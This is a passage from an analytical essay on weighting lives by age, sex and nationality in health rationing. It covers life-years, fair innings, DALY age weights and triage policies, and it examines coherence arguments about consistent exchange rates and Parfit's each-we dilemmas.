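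Most people will find it easier to accept that numbers count than to accept any of this, and in David's case they have good reason. Parfit argued that five deaths are worse than one because David would lose as much as any of the five, and together they would lose more. This argument does not support the lives-saved goal in general, because it depends on the individual losses being equal. When the choice is between a child and several pensioners, the same reasoning requires us to ask how much each of them would lose.

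### Counting years instead of lives

The obvious measure of that loss is years of life. To count the years lost to a disease, researchers look up how much longer each person who died could have expected to live, given their age, and add up the results. Martinez, Soliz and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, recommend this measure to health agencies, partly because many alternatives capture early deaths poorly.

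Life expectancy alone produces most of the five-to-one ratio between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old in Yudkowsky's example. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2021, gave a 10-year-old another 69 years and an 80-year-old another 9. These figures also yield an estimate for a 70-year-old. Suppose that three quarters of 70-year-olds reach 80, which is roughly right for the United States, and that the others die on average halfway through the decade. A 70-year-old can then expect another

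0.75 × (10 + 9) + 0.25 × 5 = 15.5 years.

An administrator who simply maximised life-years would count one 10-year-old, with 69 expected years left, as about four and a half 70-year-olds, with 15.5 years left each. He would also approve of the trade that Yudkowsky describes, in which Robert moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. If the old people are 70 and the children are 10, the trade gains 138 life-years and loses 124.

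An administrator who counts each child as five 70-year-olds would disagree with a life-year maximiser only in close cases. If he had to choose between three children and fourteen 70-year-olds, he would save the children, because three times five is more than fourteen. The life-year maximiser would save the 70-year-olds, who would gain 217 years in total against the children's 207. So if Robert gives up the goal of saving the most lives and adopts a five-to-one weight, he still maximises a weighted total, which comes close to life-years. His spending can be as orderly as before.

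The weights match remaining life-years less closely at other ages. Yudkowsky also imagines a Robert who values a 50-year-old's life at a third of a 10-year-old's. A 50-year-old has about 30 years left, so weighting by remaining life-years would value that life at more than two fifths of the 10-year-old's.

Caplan thinks that it takes at least a hundred 80-year-olds, and probably more like a thousand, to equal one 10-year-old, but counting life-years with his life expectancy figures gives a ratio of less than eight. He also argues that the young lose healthier years and that their families miss them more and for longer. Together, those two reasons would have to multiply the ratio by 13 to reach a hundred and by 130 to reach a thousand, and he quantifies neither. The argument from grief also implies that a child with no family is worth less than one whose parents are alive, which few people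 would accept.

However, another economist, Jeremy Horpedahl, told Caplan that estimates based on what people would pay for their own safety give a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old about the same value, and middle-aged people perhaps two or three times as much. Caplan called this "positively insane", because it would mean that the value of a person's remaining life rises between 20 and 50 even though they have fewer years left. He blamed the pattern on young people's lack of money and their carelessness about risk. He has a point about money, because a 20-year-old who cannot afford a safer car does not have less to lose in a crash.

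Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Valuing Mortality Risk* notes that analysts can put a price on a statistical life, a life-year or a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), and that their choice changes the relative value of protecting people of different ages. Official guidance on which to use varies between countries.

### Fair innings and complete lives

Maximising life-years favours the young only because they usually have longer to live. The philosopher Greg Bognar described a case without that difference, in which there is one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, who would each live ten more years with it. A life-year maximiser has no reason to prefer either patient. Many people would save the 20-year-old, because the other patient has already had fifty more years of life. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) examines six proposals from philosophy and health economics that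 would give the old lower priority even when the expected benefit is the same.

The fair innings argument is the best known of these. John Harris set it out in *The Value of Life* (1985), although he was generally a critic of rationing by age. It holds that everyone deserves the chance to reach some reasonable age, such as 70. Someone who dies earlier has missed out on something they were owed, and any years beyond that age are a bonus. Taken literally, the argument implies that a 10-year-old and a 60-year-old have equal priority, since neither has had a fair innings, but that a 69-year-old has priority over a 71-year-old.

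In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the economist Alan Williams proposed removing this sudden drop by giving steadily more weight to health gains for people who can expect fewer healthy years over their whole lives. That usually helps the young, but it also helps poor people of any age, because they tend to have shorter and less healthy lives.

Parfit had used similar reasoning about pain in his reply to Taurek. He imagined one person who faces a day of agony and many others who face a day of minor pain but were in agony yesterday. He argued that the single person would not be the worst off overall, because we have to compare whole lives, including past suffering. The fair innings argument makes the same comparison with years already lived.

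Bognar defends a gradual version of the fair innings argument, in which people who have already had more of a good have weaker claims to more of it. Davies (2015), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, argues that this cannot fully justify rationing by age until its supporters decide whether and how time should affect the strength of people's claims. For example, they have to say whether a happy decade fifty years ago weakens someone's claim to treatment as much as one that has just ended.

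Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel combined several of these ideas in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009). Their complete lives system considers age, prognosis and the number of people saved. It uses lotteries to choose between similar patients and, in public health emergencies, gives some priority to people whose work helps to save others. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the highest priority, and younger and older people get less. The system ranks adolescents above infants partly because adolescents have already received years of education and parental care, which would be wasted if they died. A 10-year-old would therefore have lower priority than a 20-year-old, even though saving the 10-year-old would usually save more years of life.

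### The age weights in the DALY

The same hump once appeared in the world's main statistics on disease. A disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, is one lost year of healthy life. When Christopher Murray and his colleagues developed the measure in the 1990s for the World Bank and the World Health Organization, they multiplied each year by a weight that depended on the age, x, at which the person would have lived it:

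w(x) = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x).

The constant 0.04 puts the peak at age 25 (1/0.04). The constant 0.1658 scales the weights so that the estimated worldwide burden of disease is about the same as without them. A year of life has a weight of 0.16 at age 1, 1.11 at age 10, 1.53 at age 25 and 0.71 at age 70. Murray gave more weight to the middle years of life because children and the elderly depend on working-age adults, so illness in those adults also harms other people. The standard DALY also discounted future years by 3% a year.

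These choices greatly affect the comparison between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old. The value assigned to a death at age a is the sum of w(x)e^(−0.03(x−a)) over the years from a to the age the person could have expected to reach. The life expectancies above, 69 and 15.5 years, give the following results.

| How to measure the loss | 70-year-olds equal to one 10-year-old |
|---|---|
| Lives | 1 |
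| Life-years | 4.5 |
| Life-years with 3% discounting | 2.3 |
| Life-years with the DALY age weights | 8.8 |
| Life-years with both | 5.1 |

The original DALY comes closest to Yudkowsky's five, although nothing in his essay suggests that he had it in mind.

Critics objected to both adjustments. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson, in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years: A Critical Review* (1997), argued against valuing a person's health by their usefulness to others. If supporting dependants raises the value of a year of a 30-year-old's life, the same logic would raise it further for a nurse or someone with a high income. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the main DALY estimates, dropped both age weights and discounting in its 2010 edition after consulting philosophers and economists. The researchers wanted the DALY to measure lost health and leave others to decide whose health matters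 more. But even without weights, a count of lost years is not neutral between ages, as the second row of the table shows.

Organisations that spend money still have to answer the question that the statisticians set aside. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, set its own weights by combining its donors' answers (60%), years of life lost (30%) and earlier staff views (10%). GiveWell (2020) valued preventing the death of a child under five from malaria at 116.9 units and preventing a malaria death at five or over at 83.1, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Its donors valued the lives of people aged about 10 to 60 slightly more than years of life lost would suggest. GiveWell found this sensible because people of those ages are the most likely to have dependants, which was also Murray's reason.

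GiveWell also departed from life-years at the start of life. Counting years of life lost gives no value to preventing a stillbirth, even late in pregnancy, but a very high value to preventing a death just after birth. GiveWell thought it more plausible for the value to rise gradually from before birth through early childhood, as it did in the donors' weights.

### Age discrimination

The simplest objection to all these proposals is that they discriminate by age. Persad and colleagues answered that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through it. A rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds once favoured every 65-year-old too, so it treats people alike over a whole life. This is a good defence of a rule that has been in force for a lifetime, but it is weaker when a hospital adopts the rule this year, because its 70-year-old patients get lower priority now without having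 had the benefit when they were young.

Harris's deeper objection is also the best defence of counting lives. He argued that someone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whether they would have had five more years or fifty. If each person's wish to live is what matters, a 70-year-old has as much at stake as a 10-year-old, and the two should count equally. But this is hard to accept for very short extensions of life. A patient who would gain one more hour may want it as much as another wants fifty years, yet few people would toss a coin to decide which of them to save.

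Maximising life-years also means treating people of the same age differently. American women live about five years longer than men on average, and rich people live longer than poor people. A consistent life-year maximiser would therefore favour women over men, the rich over the poor, and healthy patients over those whose disabilities shorten their lives. Williams's version of fair innings would often do the opposite, since it gives extra weight to people with shorter expected lives. An administrator who uses age but refuses to use sex, wealth or disability can't justify that choice by the goal of maximising life-years, though they may have other good reasons, such as respect for equal citizenship.

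### What triage guidelines adopt

The Covid-19 pandemic forced hospitals to write policies on who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Antommaria and colleagues (2020), in *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, examined 26 policies from American hospitals. All but one considered how much a patient would benefit. Half used age in some way, and nine included a lottery.

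National guidance also varied. In March 2020, Italy's society of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors said that intensive care might need an age limit, to favour patients who were more likely to survive and, after that, those with more years to gain. The society later rejected fixed age limits and told doctors to consider age as part of a patient's overall condition. Germany went further in 2022 with a law that allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and ruled out age and disability as grounds for lower priority. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2025, partly because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it, so the ruling did not settle which criteria are fair.

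US federal law restricts age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In April 2020, Alabama agreed with the federal health department's civil rights office to stop using ventilator guidelines that had drawn complaints about their treatment of older and disabled patients.

In 2020, Douglas White and Bernard Lo published an influential American framework meant to respect several of these aims at once. It scored patients on their chance of leaving hospital alive and gave worse scores to those whose other illnesses would probably kill them within one year or within five. Ties were broken in favour of the patient in the younger of several broad age bands. A 10-year-old and a healthy 70-year-old with the same chance of recovery would get the same score, because both could expect to live more than five years, and the child's extra decades would matter only as a tie-breaker. The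 framework comes close to counting lives equally, but it does so by choosing five years as the point beyond which extra life no longer affects the score.

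## Counting one person as several others

An administrator who gives children extra weight will sometimes turn down the cheaper way of saving a life. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, who values one child as much as five old people and moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. If each old person counts as 1 unit, the two children count as 10 and the eight old people as 8.

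| Use of $100,000 | Lives saved | Cost per life | Weighted units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | $50,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Old people | 8 | $12,500 | 8 | $12,500 |

Robert pays $50,000 per life to save the children and refuses to save old people at $12,500 each. No single price per life fits both decisions, because it would have to be at least $50,000 and at most $12,500. But if each child counts as five old people, any price between $10,000 and $12,500 per old person saved fits both.

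### What fails and what survives

Robert no longer aims to save the most lives, and six more people die than if he did. He therefore fails the single-price test, which checks spending against that goal, but his choice has no other fault. It isn't dominated, because one plan saves more children, the other saves more old people, and he cares about both. His ranking of plans is complete and transitive because he ranks them by their weighted totals. It also respects the Pareto principle, because every patient has a positive weight and so saving one more person always raises the total.

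An auditor who sees only costs and survivors can't tell whether Robert is wasting money or weighting lives, so the auditor has to ask what he is trying to do. If he says that he wants to save as many people as possible, his choice contradicts him. If he says that a child counts five times, the auditor should redo the calculation with weights. Where project i saves nᵢ(g) people from group g, and w(g) is the weight of that group, its value is

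vᵢ = Σ w(g) × nᵢ(g), added up over the groups.

The earlier derivation then works with vᵢ in place of the number of lives. Robert funds projects whose cost per unit, cᵢ/vᵢ, is below 1/λ, where λ is now the number of units that one more dollar would buy. If 1/λ is $11,000, he will pay up to $11,000 to save an old person and up to $55,000 to save a child, so he has two prices per life, in a fixed ratio. The guidance that the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew had the same structure, with about $13 million for an adult and $26 million for a child. If a child counts as two adults, a single price of about $13 million per adult would have fitted every decision that followed the guidance.

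Some choices are incoherent even with these weights. If Robert could have saved other children for $20,000 each, he would have been paying $10,000 per unit while refusing units at $4,000. He could have moved the $100,000 and saved five children instead of two.

He also tells us more about his weights than we could infer from his choice. Someone who prefers saving two children to saving eight old people must count a child as at least four old people, but could count a child as five or fifty. If they later saved six old people instead of one child, their weight for a child could be at most six. Any weight from four to six would fit both decisions.

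### Three age groups and the product rule

With two age groups, Robert has one exchange rate, and it can only conflict with the rate he uses on another occasion. If he adds a third group, he has three rates, and they have to agree with one another. The requirement is the product rule, by which the rate from A to B times the rate from B to C equals the rate from A to C. Anyone with fixed weights obeys it automatically, because each rate is one weight divided by another and the middle weight cancels:

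w(A)/w(B) × w(B)/w(C) = w(A)/w(C).

Now let Robert treat one child as equal to three 50-year-olds, and one 50-year-old as equal to two 70-year-olds. By the product rule, a child equals six 70-year-olds. But when Robert compares children with 70-year-olds directly, he says that one child equals four. He has set aside money to save six 70-year-olds when three proposals arrive, each of which uses the same money:

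1. He can save three 50-year-olds instead. He counts each as two 70-year-olds, so he accepts.
2. He can save one child instead of the three 50-year-olds. He considers these equal too and accepts.
3. He can save four 70-year-olds instead of the child. He accepts again.

He now saves four 70-year-olds where he could have saved six, and nobody in any other group has gained.

Robert was indifferent at each step, so he could have declined, but with larger numbers he would strictly prefer each change. At the same rates, he would prefer saving 301 people aged 50 to saving 600 aged 70, then 101 children to those 301, and then 405 people aged 70 to the 101 children. He would think every change was an improvement, even though 195 fewer people would survive than under the first option.

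If the proposals came in the opposite order, Robert would gain lives. He would move from four 70-year-olds to one child, then to three 50-year-olds, then to six 70-year-olds. This gain doesn't justify his rates, because whether he saves or loses lives depends on the order of the proposals. With a direct rate of eight, he would lose lives in this order and gain them in the original one. Only a direct rate of six matches the rate he gets by going through 50-year-olds.

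*Finding the Markets in the Math* (2024) traces the general result to the economist Augustin Cournot, writing in 1838. A set of exchange rates comes from a set of prices if and only if the rates multiply to one around every closed loop. Robert's rates from children to 50-year-olds, to 70-year-olds and back to children multiply to 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5. In a currency market without fees, a trader could profit by going round such a loop, or by going round it the other way if the product were below one. When the rates around every loop multiply to one, every route to a group gives the same rate, so we can find the weights by setting one group at 1 and reading off the others' rates against it.

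Ten age groups have 45 pairwise exchange rates, but Robert can choose only nine of them freely if they are to come from a set of weights. Once he has compared one group with each of the other nine, the product rule fixes the remaining 36.

In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle* (2003), the health economists Dolan and Tsuchiya call the product rule cardinal transitivity. It is also called multiplicative transitivity, as in the title of *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (2004). Dolan and Tsuchiya distinguish it from a weaker condition, ordinal transitivity, which requires only that the rate between someone's highest and lowest groups be more extreme than either rate involving the middle group. Robert meets the weaker condition, because four is more than three and more than two. He also ranks one child above one 50-year-old and one 50-year-old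 above one 70-year-old, as anyone with steady age weights might. His preferences form a cycle only when he compares different numbers of people.

The product rule assumes that an exchange rate stays the same however many people are involved. Dolan and Tsuchiya point out that people may care about the difference between the sizes of two groups as well as the ratio. Someone could think that one 50-year-old equals two 70-year-olds but that three 50-year-olds equal only four 70-year-olds. That person would turn down the first proposal, since they would rather save six 70-year-olds than three 50-year-olds, and the loop would never start. Without a fixed exchange rate between the two ages, they could still rank every plan consistently. So three answers that break the product rule are evidence of waste only if the person would apply the same rates to larger and smaller groups.

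### Apples, oranges and changing rates

Yudkowsky makes a similar point with fruit, to avoid the distraction of human lives. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

Alice's trouble is that her rate between apples and oranges changed. With only two kinds of fruit, she has no third rate that could fail to match two others. In her first trade she valued an orange at four apples or more, but by her last she was willing to give one up for three. Robert would make the same mistake if he gave up eight old people to save two children in the spring and then, in the autumn, gave up one child to save two old people and another to save three. Over the year, he would have saved the same number of children but three fewer old people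 than if he had left his plans alone.

Trades like these limit a person's exchange rates without fixing them exactly, as do almost all real hospital decisions. The product rule has a version for limits. *Non-conservative optimal transport* (2025), a mathematics paper about moving goods through a network of exchanges, proves that consistent prices exist exactly when no one-way loop of exchanges yields a gain. To check for a gain, we multiply the lowest rates that a person's choices allow. In her first trade, Alice values an orange at 4 apples or more, and in her last, she values an apple at a third of an orange or more. Since 4 × ⅓ is greater than one, no pair of fixed values can explain both trades.

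An auditor can use this version without asking anyone what a child is worth. If Robert's decisions show that he counts a child as at least three 50-year-olds, and a 50-year-old as at least two 70-year-olds, he must count a child as at least six 70-year-olds. He could then consistently save seven 70-year-olds instead of one child, but not five.

### Weights for sex and nationality

The same arithmetic applies to groups defined by something other than age. Yudkowsky says Robert might act as if 10-year-old girls were worth more than 10-year-old boys, and requires only that the relative values be consistent. If they weren't, Robert could have saved another boy without giving up anyone else.

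Two imaginary administrators show how little this requires. A fixed sum can save two girls or three boys in the heart ward, and three girls or two boys in the cancer ward.

| | Heart ward | Cancer ward | Girls saved | Boys saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First administrator | 2 girls | 3 girls | 5 | 0 |
| Second administrator | 2 girls | 2 boys | 2 | 2 |
| Available alternative | 3 boys | 3 girls | 3 | 3 |

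The first administrator counts every girl as two boys. By her weights, five girls are worth 10 boys, while three girls and three boys are worth only 9, so she has made no mistake. The second administrator saves two girls and two boys, but his choice is dominated. In one ward he counts a girl as at least one and a half boys, and in the other he counts a boy as at least one and a half girls. Swapping the two decisions would have saved another girl and another boy. A coherence argument therefore counts against his choice but not against hers, even though she leaves every boy to die.

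Nationality works the same way. An official who counts one compatriot as ten foreigners will spend $100,000 on saving two compatriots instead of fifteen foreigners, because 20 units are more than 15. If one foreigner's life is the unit, this choice is consistent with any price between $5,000 and about $6,667 per unit. Most people would find the official's weights appalling, but explaining what is wrong with them requires a premise about the equal standing of the people involved.

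### What anonymity adds

Anonymity, the principle that it makes no difference who receives a benefit, is one such premise. If a girl and a boy of the same age have the same prospects, saving either is equally good, so their weights must be equal.

Together with the Pareto principle and transitivity, anonymity implies that we should save the greater number. Kamm's argument about Ann, Ben and Carol reached this result for two people against one. Brooks reports in *Saving the Greatest Number* that the philosopher Iwao Hirose restated the argument to justify saving the two without combining their claims. The same steps work for larger groups, and none of them involves adding up lives or putting a price on them. Saving three people in one lifeboat is as good as saving three of the five in another, and saving all five is better still.

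Lee, in *Against Hirose's Argument for Saving the Greater Number*, grants that Hirose's method reaches its result but denies that Hirose has given us a reason to adopt it. A defender of counting lives needs a reason other than coherence, because the official with ten-to-one weights rejects only anonymity. His preferences satisfy the Pareto principle and transitivity, so no series of proposals, each of which he prefers to the one before, will bring him back to where he started.

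Whether anonymity also forbids age weights depends on what we treat as the benefit. If the benefit is being rescued today, saving a 10-year-old and saving a 70-year-old differ only in who receives it, so counting the child five times violates anonymity. But we could also describe the outcomes by how long each person lives. On the life expectancies used earlier, if Robert saves the child, one person lives to 79 and the other dies at 70. If he saves the 70-year-old, one dies at 10 and the other lives to about 85. Swapping names doesn't turn the first pair of lives into the second, so anonymity leaves open which outcome is better. If the choice is between a girl and a boy who are both 10 and would each live to 79 if saved, either outcome has one life of 10 years and one of 79, so anonymity makes the outcomes equally good.

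An administrator who thinks in terms of whole lives can therefore weight patients by age and still reject weights for sex or nationality. But where girls can expect to live longer than boys, the pairs of lives differ slightly, and anonymity no longer rules out slightly favouring girls for the extra years they would gain, though it still rules out favouring them for being girls.

### Dividing patients into smaller groups

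Every grouping involves a limited form of anonymity. When Robert gives all 10-year-olds the same weight, he treats them as interchangeable, so his choice about one constrains his choices about the others. Smaller groups impose fewer such constraints. Yudkowsky acknowledges in passing that logic doesn't make all apples equal and that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". If the same is true of patients, most of the test no longer applies.

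Suppose that on Monday Robert saves two children instead of eight old people, and on Tuesday he saves three old people instead of two children. If all children have one weight and all old people another, he has contradicted himself, because Monday's choice implies that a child counts for at least four old people, and Tuesday's implies that a child counts for at most one and a half. But perhaps Monday's children had heart disease and Tuesday's had cancer, and Robert says that he gives more weight to children with heart disease. The two groups of children then have different weights, and the contradiction is gone. He can always find a difference like this, since no two patients are exactly alike.

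If each group shrinks to one person, Robert could choose almost any plan and find weights to fit it. He assigns a weight of 1 to everyone he saves, and gives the people he lets die weights so small that they add up to less than 1. Any plan that leaves out even one of the people he saved then has a lower total than his, so only a plan that saves all of them and someone else could beat it. In a single round of spending, the only mistake we can still detect is therefore a violation of the Pareto principle.

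Robert's worst decision comes in the version where he has $1 million and spends all of it on Johnny's liver, although nurses' training and a dialysis machine would have saved 103 people. Even this decision is coherent if Johnny counts as 1 and every other patient as one twenty-thousandth. The liver then costs $1 million per unit, the training $2 million and the dialysis machine more than $600 million, so a price of $1.5 million per unit fits everything that Robert bought and refused.

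If the same people came up in several decisions before any of them was treated, their weights would also have to agree across those decisions. An auditor can rarely check this, because a patient whom Robert has saved or lost doesn't usually return in the next budget. The auditor would do better to make Robert name his groups and their weights before he knows who needs treatment, so that he can't invent a category to suit a decision he has already made. But someone still has to decide which differences between patients may count, and why patients who differ only in other ways should be interchangeable.

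### When each person's weights are steady

Steady weights protect one decision-maker from dominated choices, but not several who act separately. Suppose one hospital counts a child as five 70-year-olds and another counts a child as two. The first can save one child or four 70-year-olds and chooses the child. The second can save one child or three 70-year-olds and chooses the 70-year-olds. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have saved one child and four 70-year-olds between them. Both hospitals follow the product rule, yet together they save one fewer 70-year-old and no more children than they could have. *Finding the Markets in the Math* notes a parallel in betting, where bookmakers can profit from people whose probability judgements are individually coherent but jointly incoherent.

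The two hospitals could solve their problem by agreeing on a weight. Parents can't do this so easily, because each gives extra weight to a different child. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) examined what happens when people all act on such special obligations, and he developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he called each-we dilemmas, each person does what best achieves their own aims, but together they achieve those aims less well than they could have.

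In one of his cases, two parents who can't communicate must each choose between benefiting their own child and giving the other's child a somewhat greater benefit. For example, suppose Nora and Sam each have a child in danger. Each parent can raise their own child's chance of survival by 10 percentage points or the other child's by 20, and each gives their own child three times the weight of the other's.

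| What they do | Nora's child | Sam's child | Total by Nora's weights | Total by Sam's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps their own child | +10 | +10 | 40 | 40 |
| Both help Nora's child | +30 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Both help Sam's child | 0 | +30 | 30 | 90 |
| Each helps the other's child | +20 | +20 | 80 | 80 |

Whatever Sam does, Nora's total is 10 higher if she helps her own child, and the same is true for Sam. So they both help their own, and each child gains 10 points instead of 20. Nora and Sam each end up with a total of 40 by their own weights, when they could each have had 80.

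Neither parent has made a dominated choice, because neither could choose what the other would do. Nora always gives her own child a weight of three and the other child a weight of one, and she would pass any test of coherence applied to her alone. The problem arises whenever parents give their own child more than twice the weight of the other child, because they could help the other child only twice as much as their own. If each parent gave their own child a weight of one and a half, each would help the other's child, and both children would be better off.

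The children's unequal weights aren't enough to cause the dilemma. If both parents counted Nora's child three times and Sam's child once, they would both help Nora's child and reach a total of 90, the highest possible under their shared weights. This would be hard on Sam's child, but the parents would have no reason to regret what they had done together. According to Parfit, the problem can occur when a moral theory gives different people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and no one's choice affects the others' choices.

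Parfit also describes an extreme case in which two strangers have four children each, all in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live when six could have. He thought that such dilemmas would be rare between two parents but were common among many people. Fishermen trying to feed their families face one when stocks are falling. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, whatever the others do, but if nobody holds back, all the children will have much less to eat. Governments that put their own citizens first can similarly leave the citizens of every country worse off.

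Parfit argued that this is an objection to partiality. A purely selfish person in the same position can reply that the theory that people should pursue their own interests is about individuals and was never meant to work for groups. Parfit argued that a defender of common-sense morality can't give that reply, since on most views morality is an answer to the question of how we should all act. Adams (1989), reviewing the argument, sums up its conclusion. Self-interest, common-sense morality and consequentialism (on which the ultimate aim is that outcomes be as good as possible) can each defeat themselves in some way, but only common-sense morality thereby fails in its own terms.

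Parfit proposed that in these cases we should all ideally do whatever best achieves each person's aims, so Nora and Sam should each help the other's child. If only some people will cooperate, each should join in once there are enough cooperators that even their own children do better than if everyone had favoured their own. He also noted that partial parents who could talk to each other would already have reason to agree to this. Nora should, out of duty to her child, promise to help Sam's if he promises to help hers, because her child then gains 20 points instead of 10.

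This is a good argument for cooperation, even for someone who doubts that morality is a collective code, since both parents prefer the result by their own weights. It is a much weaker argument against partiality, because Nora can keep the promise and still count her child three times. Parfit thought it would on the whole be better for parents to go on loving their children, even if that love sometimes prevented them from doing what his revised principle required, as in the case where two children live instead of six.

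The argument also doesn't apply when only one person has a choice to make. If Nora can help either child and Sam can do nothing, she will add 10 points to her own child's chance instead of 20 to Sam's, and no agreement could have made her child better off. A hospital administrator whose own daughter needs the money set aside for several strangers is in Nora's position. Anyone who objects to him saving her has to appeal to anonymity or to the duties of his job.

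## When inconsistent exchange rates waste lives

Fixed positive weights keep Robert from making dominated choices. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also argues the converse, that if no fixed relative value of 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds fits Robert's spending, he could have rearranged it to save more people in one of those groups without saving fewer in the other. This is true if Robert can fund projects in part. If he has to fund each project fully or not at all, his choices may fit no fixed weights even though no such rearrangement was possible.

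### The supporting line

Suppose Robert's budget currently saves 20 old people and no children. He can move money into three children's programmes, funding each fully or partly. Fully funded, vaccines would save 4 children but 4 fewer old people, antibiotics 3 children but 6 fewer old people, and transplants 2 children but 10 fewer old people.

| Children's programmes funded | Children saved | Old people saved | Total if a child counts as three old people |
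|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Vaccines | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| Vaccines and antibiotics | 7 | 10 | 31 |
| All three | 9 | 0 | 27 |

On a graph with children saved on the horizontal axis and old people saved on the vertical axis, the line joining the four plans in order falls more and more steeply. Robert can reach any point on the line by partly funding a programme, and any point beneath it by wasting money. The combinations he can achieve form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

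When the achievable set is convex, every undominated combination maximises some weighted sum. If Robert saves c* children and e* old people, and no achievable combination dominates this, then there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and at least one above zero, such that

w₁c + w₂e ≤ w₁c* + w₂e*

for every achievable combination of c children and e old people.

If a child counts as three old people, the plan that saves 7 children and 10 old people has a total of 31, and no other achievable plan has a higher one. The points with a total of 31 lie on the line 3c + e = 31, which touches the achievable set at this plan, and the rest of the set lies below it. Mathematicians call this a supporting line, and its slope is Robert's exchange rate. Any rate from two to five would work, because he accepted antibiotics when each extra child saved meant two fewer old people saved, and refused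 transplants when it meant five fewer. If he had funded the vaccines and only a third of the antibiotics, saving 5 children and 14 old people, only a rate of exactly two would fit.

To see why an undominated plan always has such a line, consider all the combinations that would save more than 7 children and more than 10 old people, which fill the region above and to the right of Robert's plan on the graph. This region is convex, and Robert can't reach any of it, or his plan would be dominated. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, so there is a line between this region and the combinations Robert can reach. The line has to pass through Robert's plan, where the two sets meet. It can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the region of better combinations. So it either slopes downwards and gives an exchange rate, or is level or vertical and gives one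 group a weight of zero. If Robert has a finite list of projects and can divide them, we can always find weights that are both positive. The same proof works for any number of groups, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

In this example, Yudkowsky is right that inconsistency wastes lives. If Robert funded antibiotics and transplants but not vaccines, he would give up five old people per child in one programme while refusing to give up one per child in another. He would save 5 children and 4 old people, when vaccines and antibiotics would have saved 7 children and 10 old people.

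Statisticians use the same kind of proof for bets. In *Coherent Preferences*, Buehler (1976) called a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would bring a uniform gain, as when a collection of bets guarantees a win for the other side. He used separating planes to show that coherent preferences could have come from a set of probabilities. A hospital often can't halve a project the way people can usually halve the stake on a bet.

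### Eight old people for two children

Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Robert gave up 8 old people for 2 children in one place and 1 child for 2 old people in another. Robert makes only these two trades. When Yudkowsky retells the example with Alice's fruit, he adds a third trade that makes her loss obvious.

Suppose he could move his money for 8 old people to surgery for 2 children, and his money for 1 child to flu treatment for 2 old people. He can accept or refuse each swap, but he can't make only part of one.

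| What Robert does | Change in children saved | Change in old people saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither swap | 0 | 0 |
| Surgery swap only | +2 | −8 |
| Flu swap only | −1 | +2 |
| Both swaps | +1 | −6 |

If Robert makes both swaps, no fixed weight fits his decisions, because the surgery swap makes sense only if a child counts as at least four old people, and the flu swap only if a child counts as at most two. Yet none of his other options dominates making both. Refusing both would save six more old people but one fewer child. Making only the surgery swap would save one more child but two fewer old people, and making only the flu swap would save two fewer children.

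Doing half the surgery swap would have been better than doing both swaps, because it would have saved one extra child and lost four old people instead of six. On a graph, it is the midpoint between doing nothing and doing the whole surgery swap, directly above the result of doing both swaps. But the achievable set contains only the four whole options, which are separate points, so it isn't convex and the theorem doesn't apply.

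Whether half a swap is possible depends on what the money buys. If it pays for two separate operations, Robert could have paid for just one, and he has let two old people die needlessly. If it buys a machine that both children need, he has wasted nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledges a similar problem when he discusses the price of a life, and limits his claim to options that are "small enough or granular enough". His claim about different groups of patients needs the same condition, but he doesn't repeat it there.

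### Many small choices

The condition matters less when Robert makes many decisions. Suppose two hospitals each offer him the same pair of swaps and he accepts all four. He saves two more children and 12 fewer old people than if he had refused them all. Accepting just one surgery swap would also have saved two more children, but only 8 fewer old people. Doing the swap in one hospital has the same effect as doing half of it in each, so Robert's plan is now dominated.

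The same is true of longer lists. Suppose Robert wants to save a certain number of children while losing as few old people as possible, and he can do any part of any swap. He never needs to leave more than one swap partly done. If two were partly done, he could do more of the one that loses fewer old people per child and less of the other, keeping the number of children the same, until one of them was either complete or abandoned. So even if he can only do whole swaps, he can get within one swap of the best plan he could make with divisible ones. A hospital that makes hundreds of small decisions at very different exchange rates is therefore almost certainly wasting lives, but conflicting rates are much weaker evidence of waste if it makes only two or three large decisions.

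### A rate that changes with the numbers

Even the two swaps can make sense together if the value of saving a child depends on how many other children Robert saves. Suppose his original plan saves 1 child and 8 old people. He values saving one child as much as saving 10 old people, two children as much as 17, and three as much as 18. Saving a second child therefore adds as much value as saving seven old people, and saving a third only as much as saving one.

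| What Robert does | Children saved | Old people saved | Total value, in old people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither swap | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Surgery swap only | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Flu swap only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both swaps | 2 | 2 | 19 |

Doing both swaps is now the best of the four options. Robert doesn't have a fixed exchange rate, but his ranking is complete and transitive, and he would never choose a dominated plan, since every extra life raises the total. If half the surgery swap were available, he would take it, because saving 2 children and 4 old people is worth 21.

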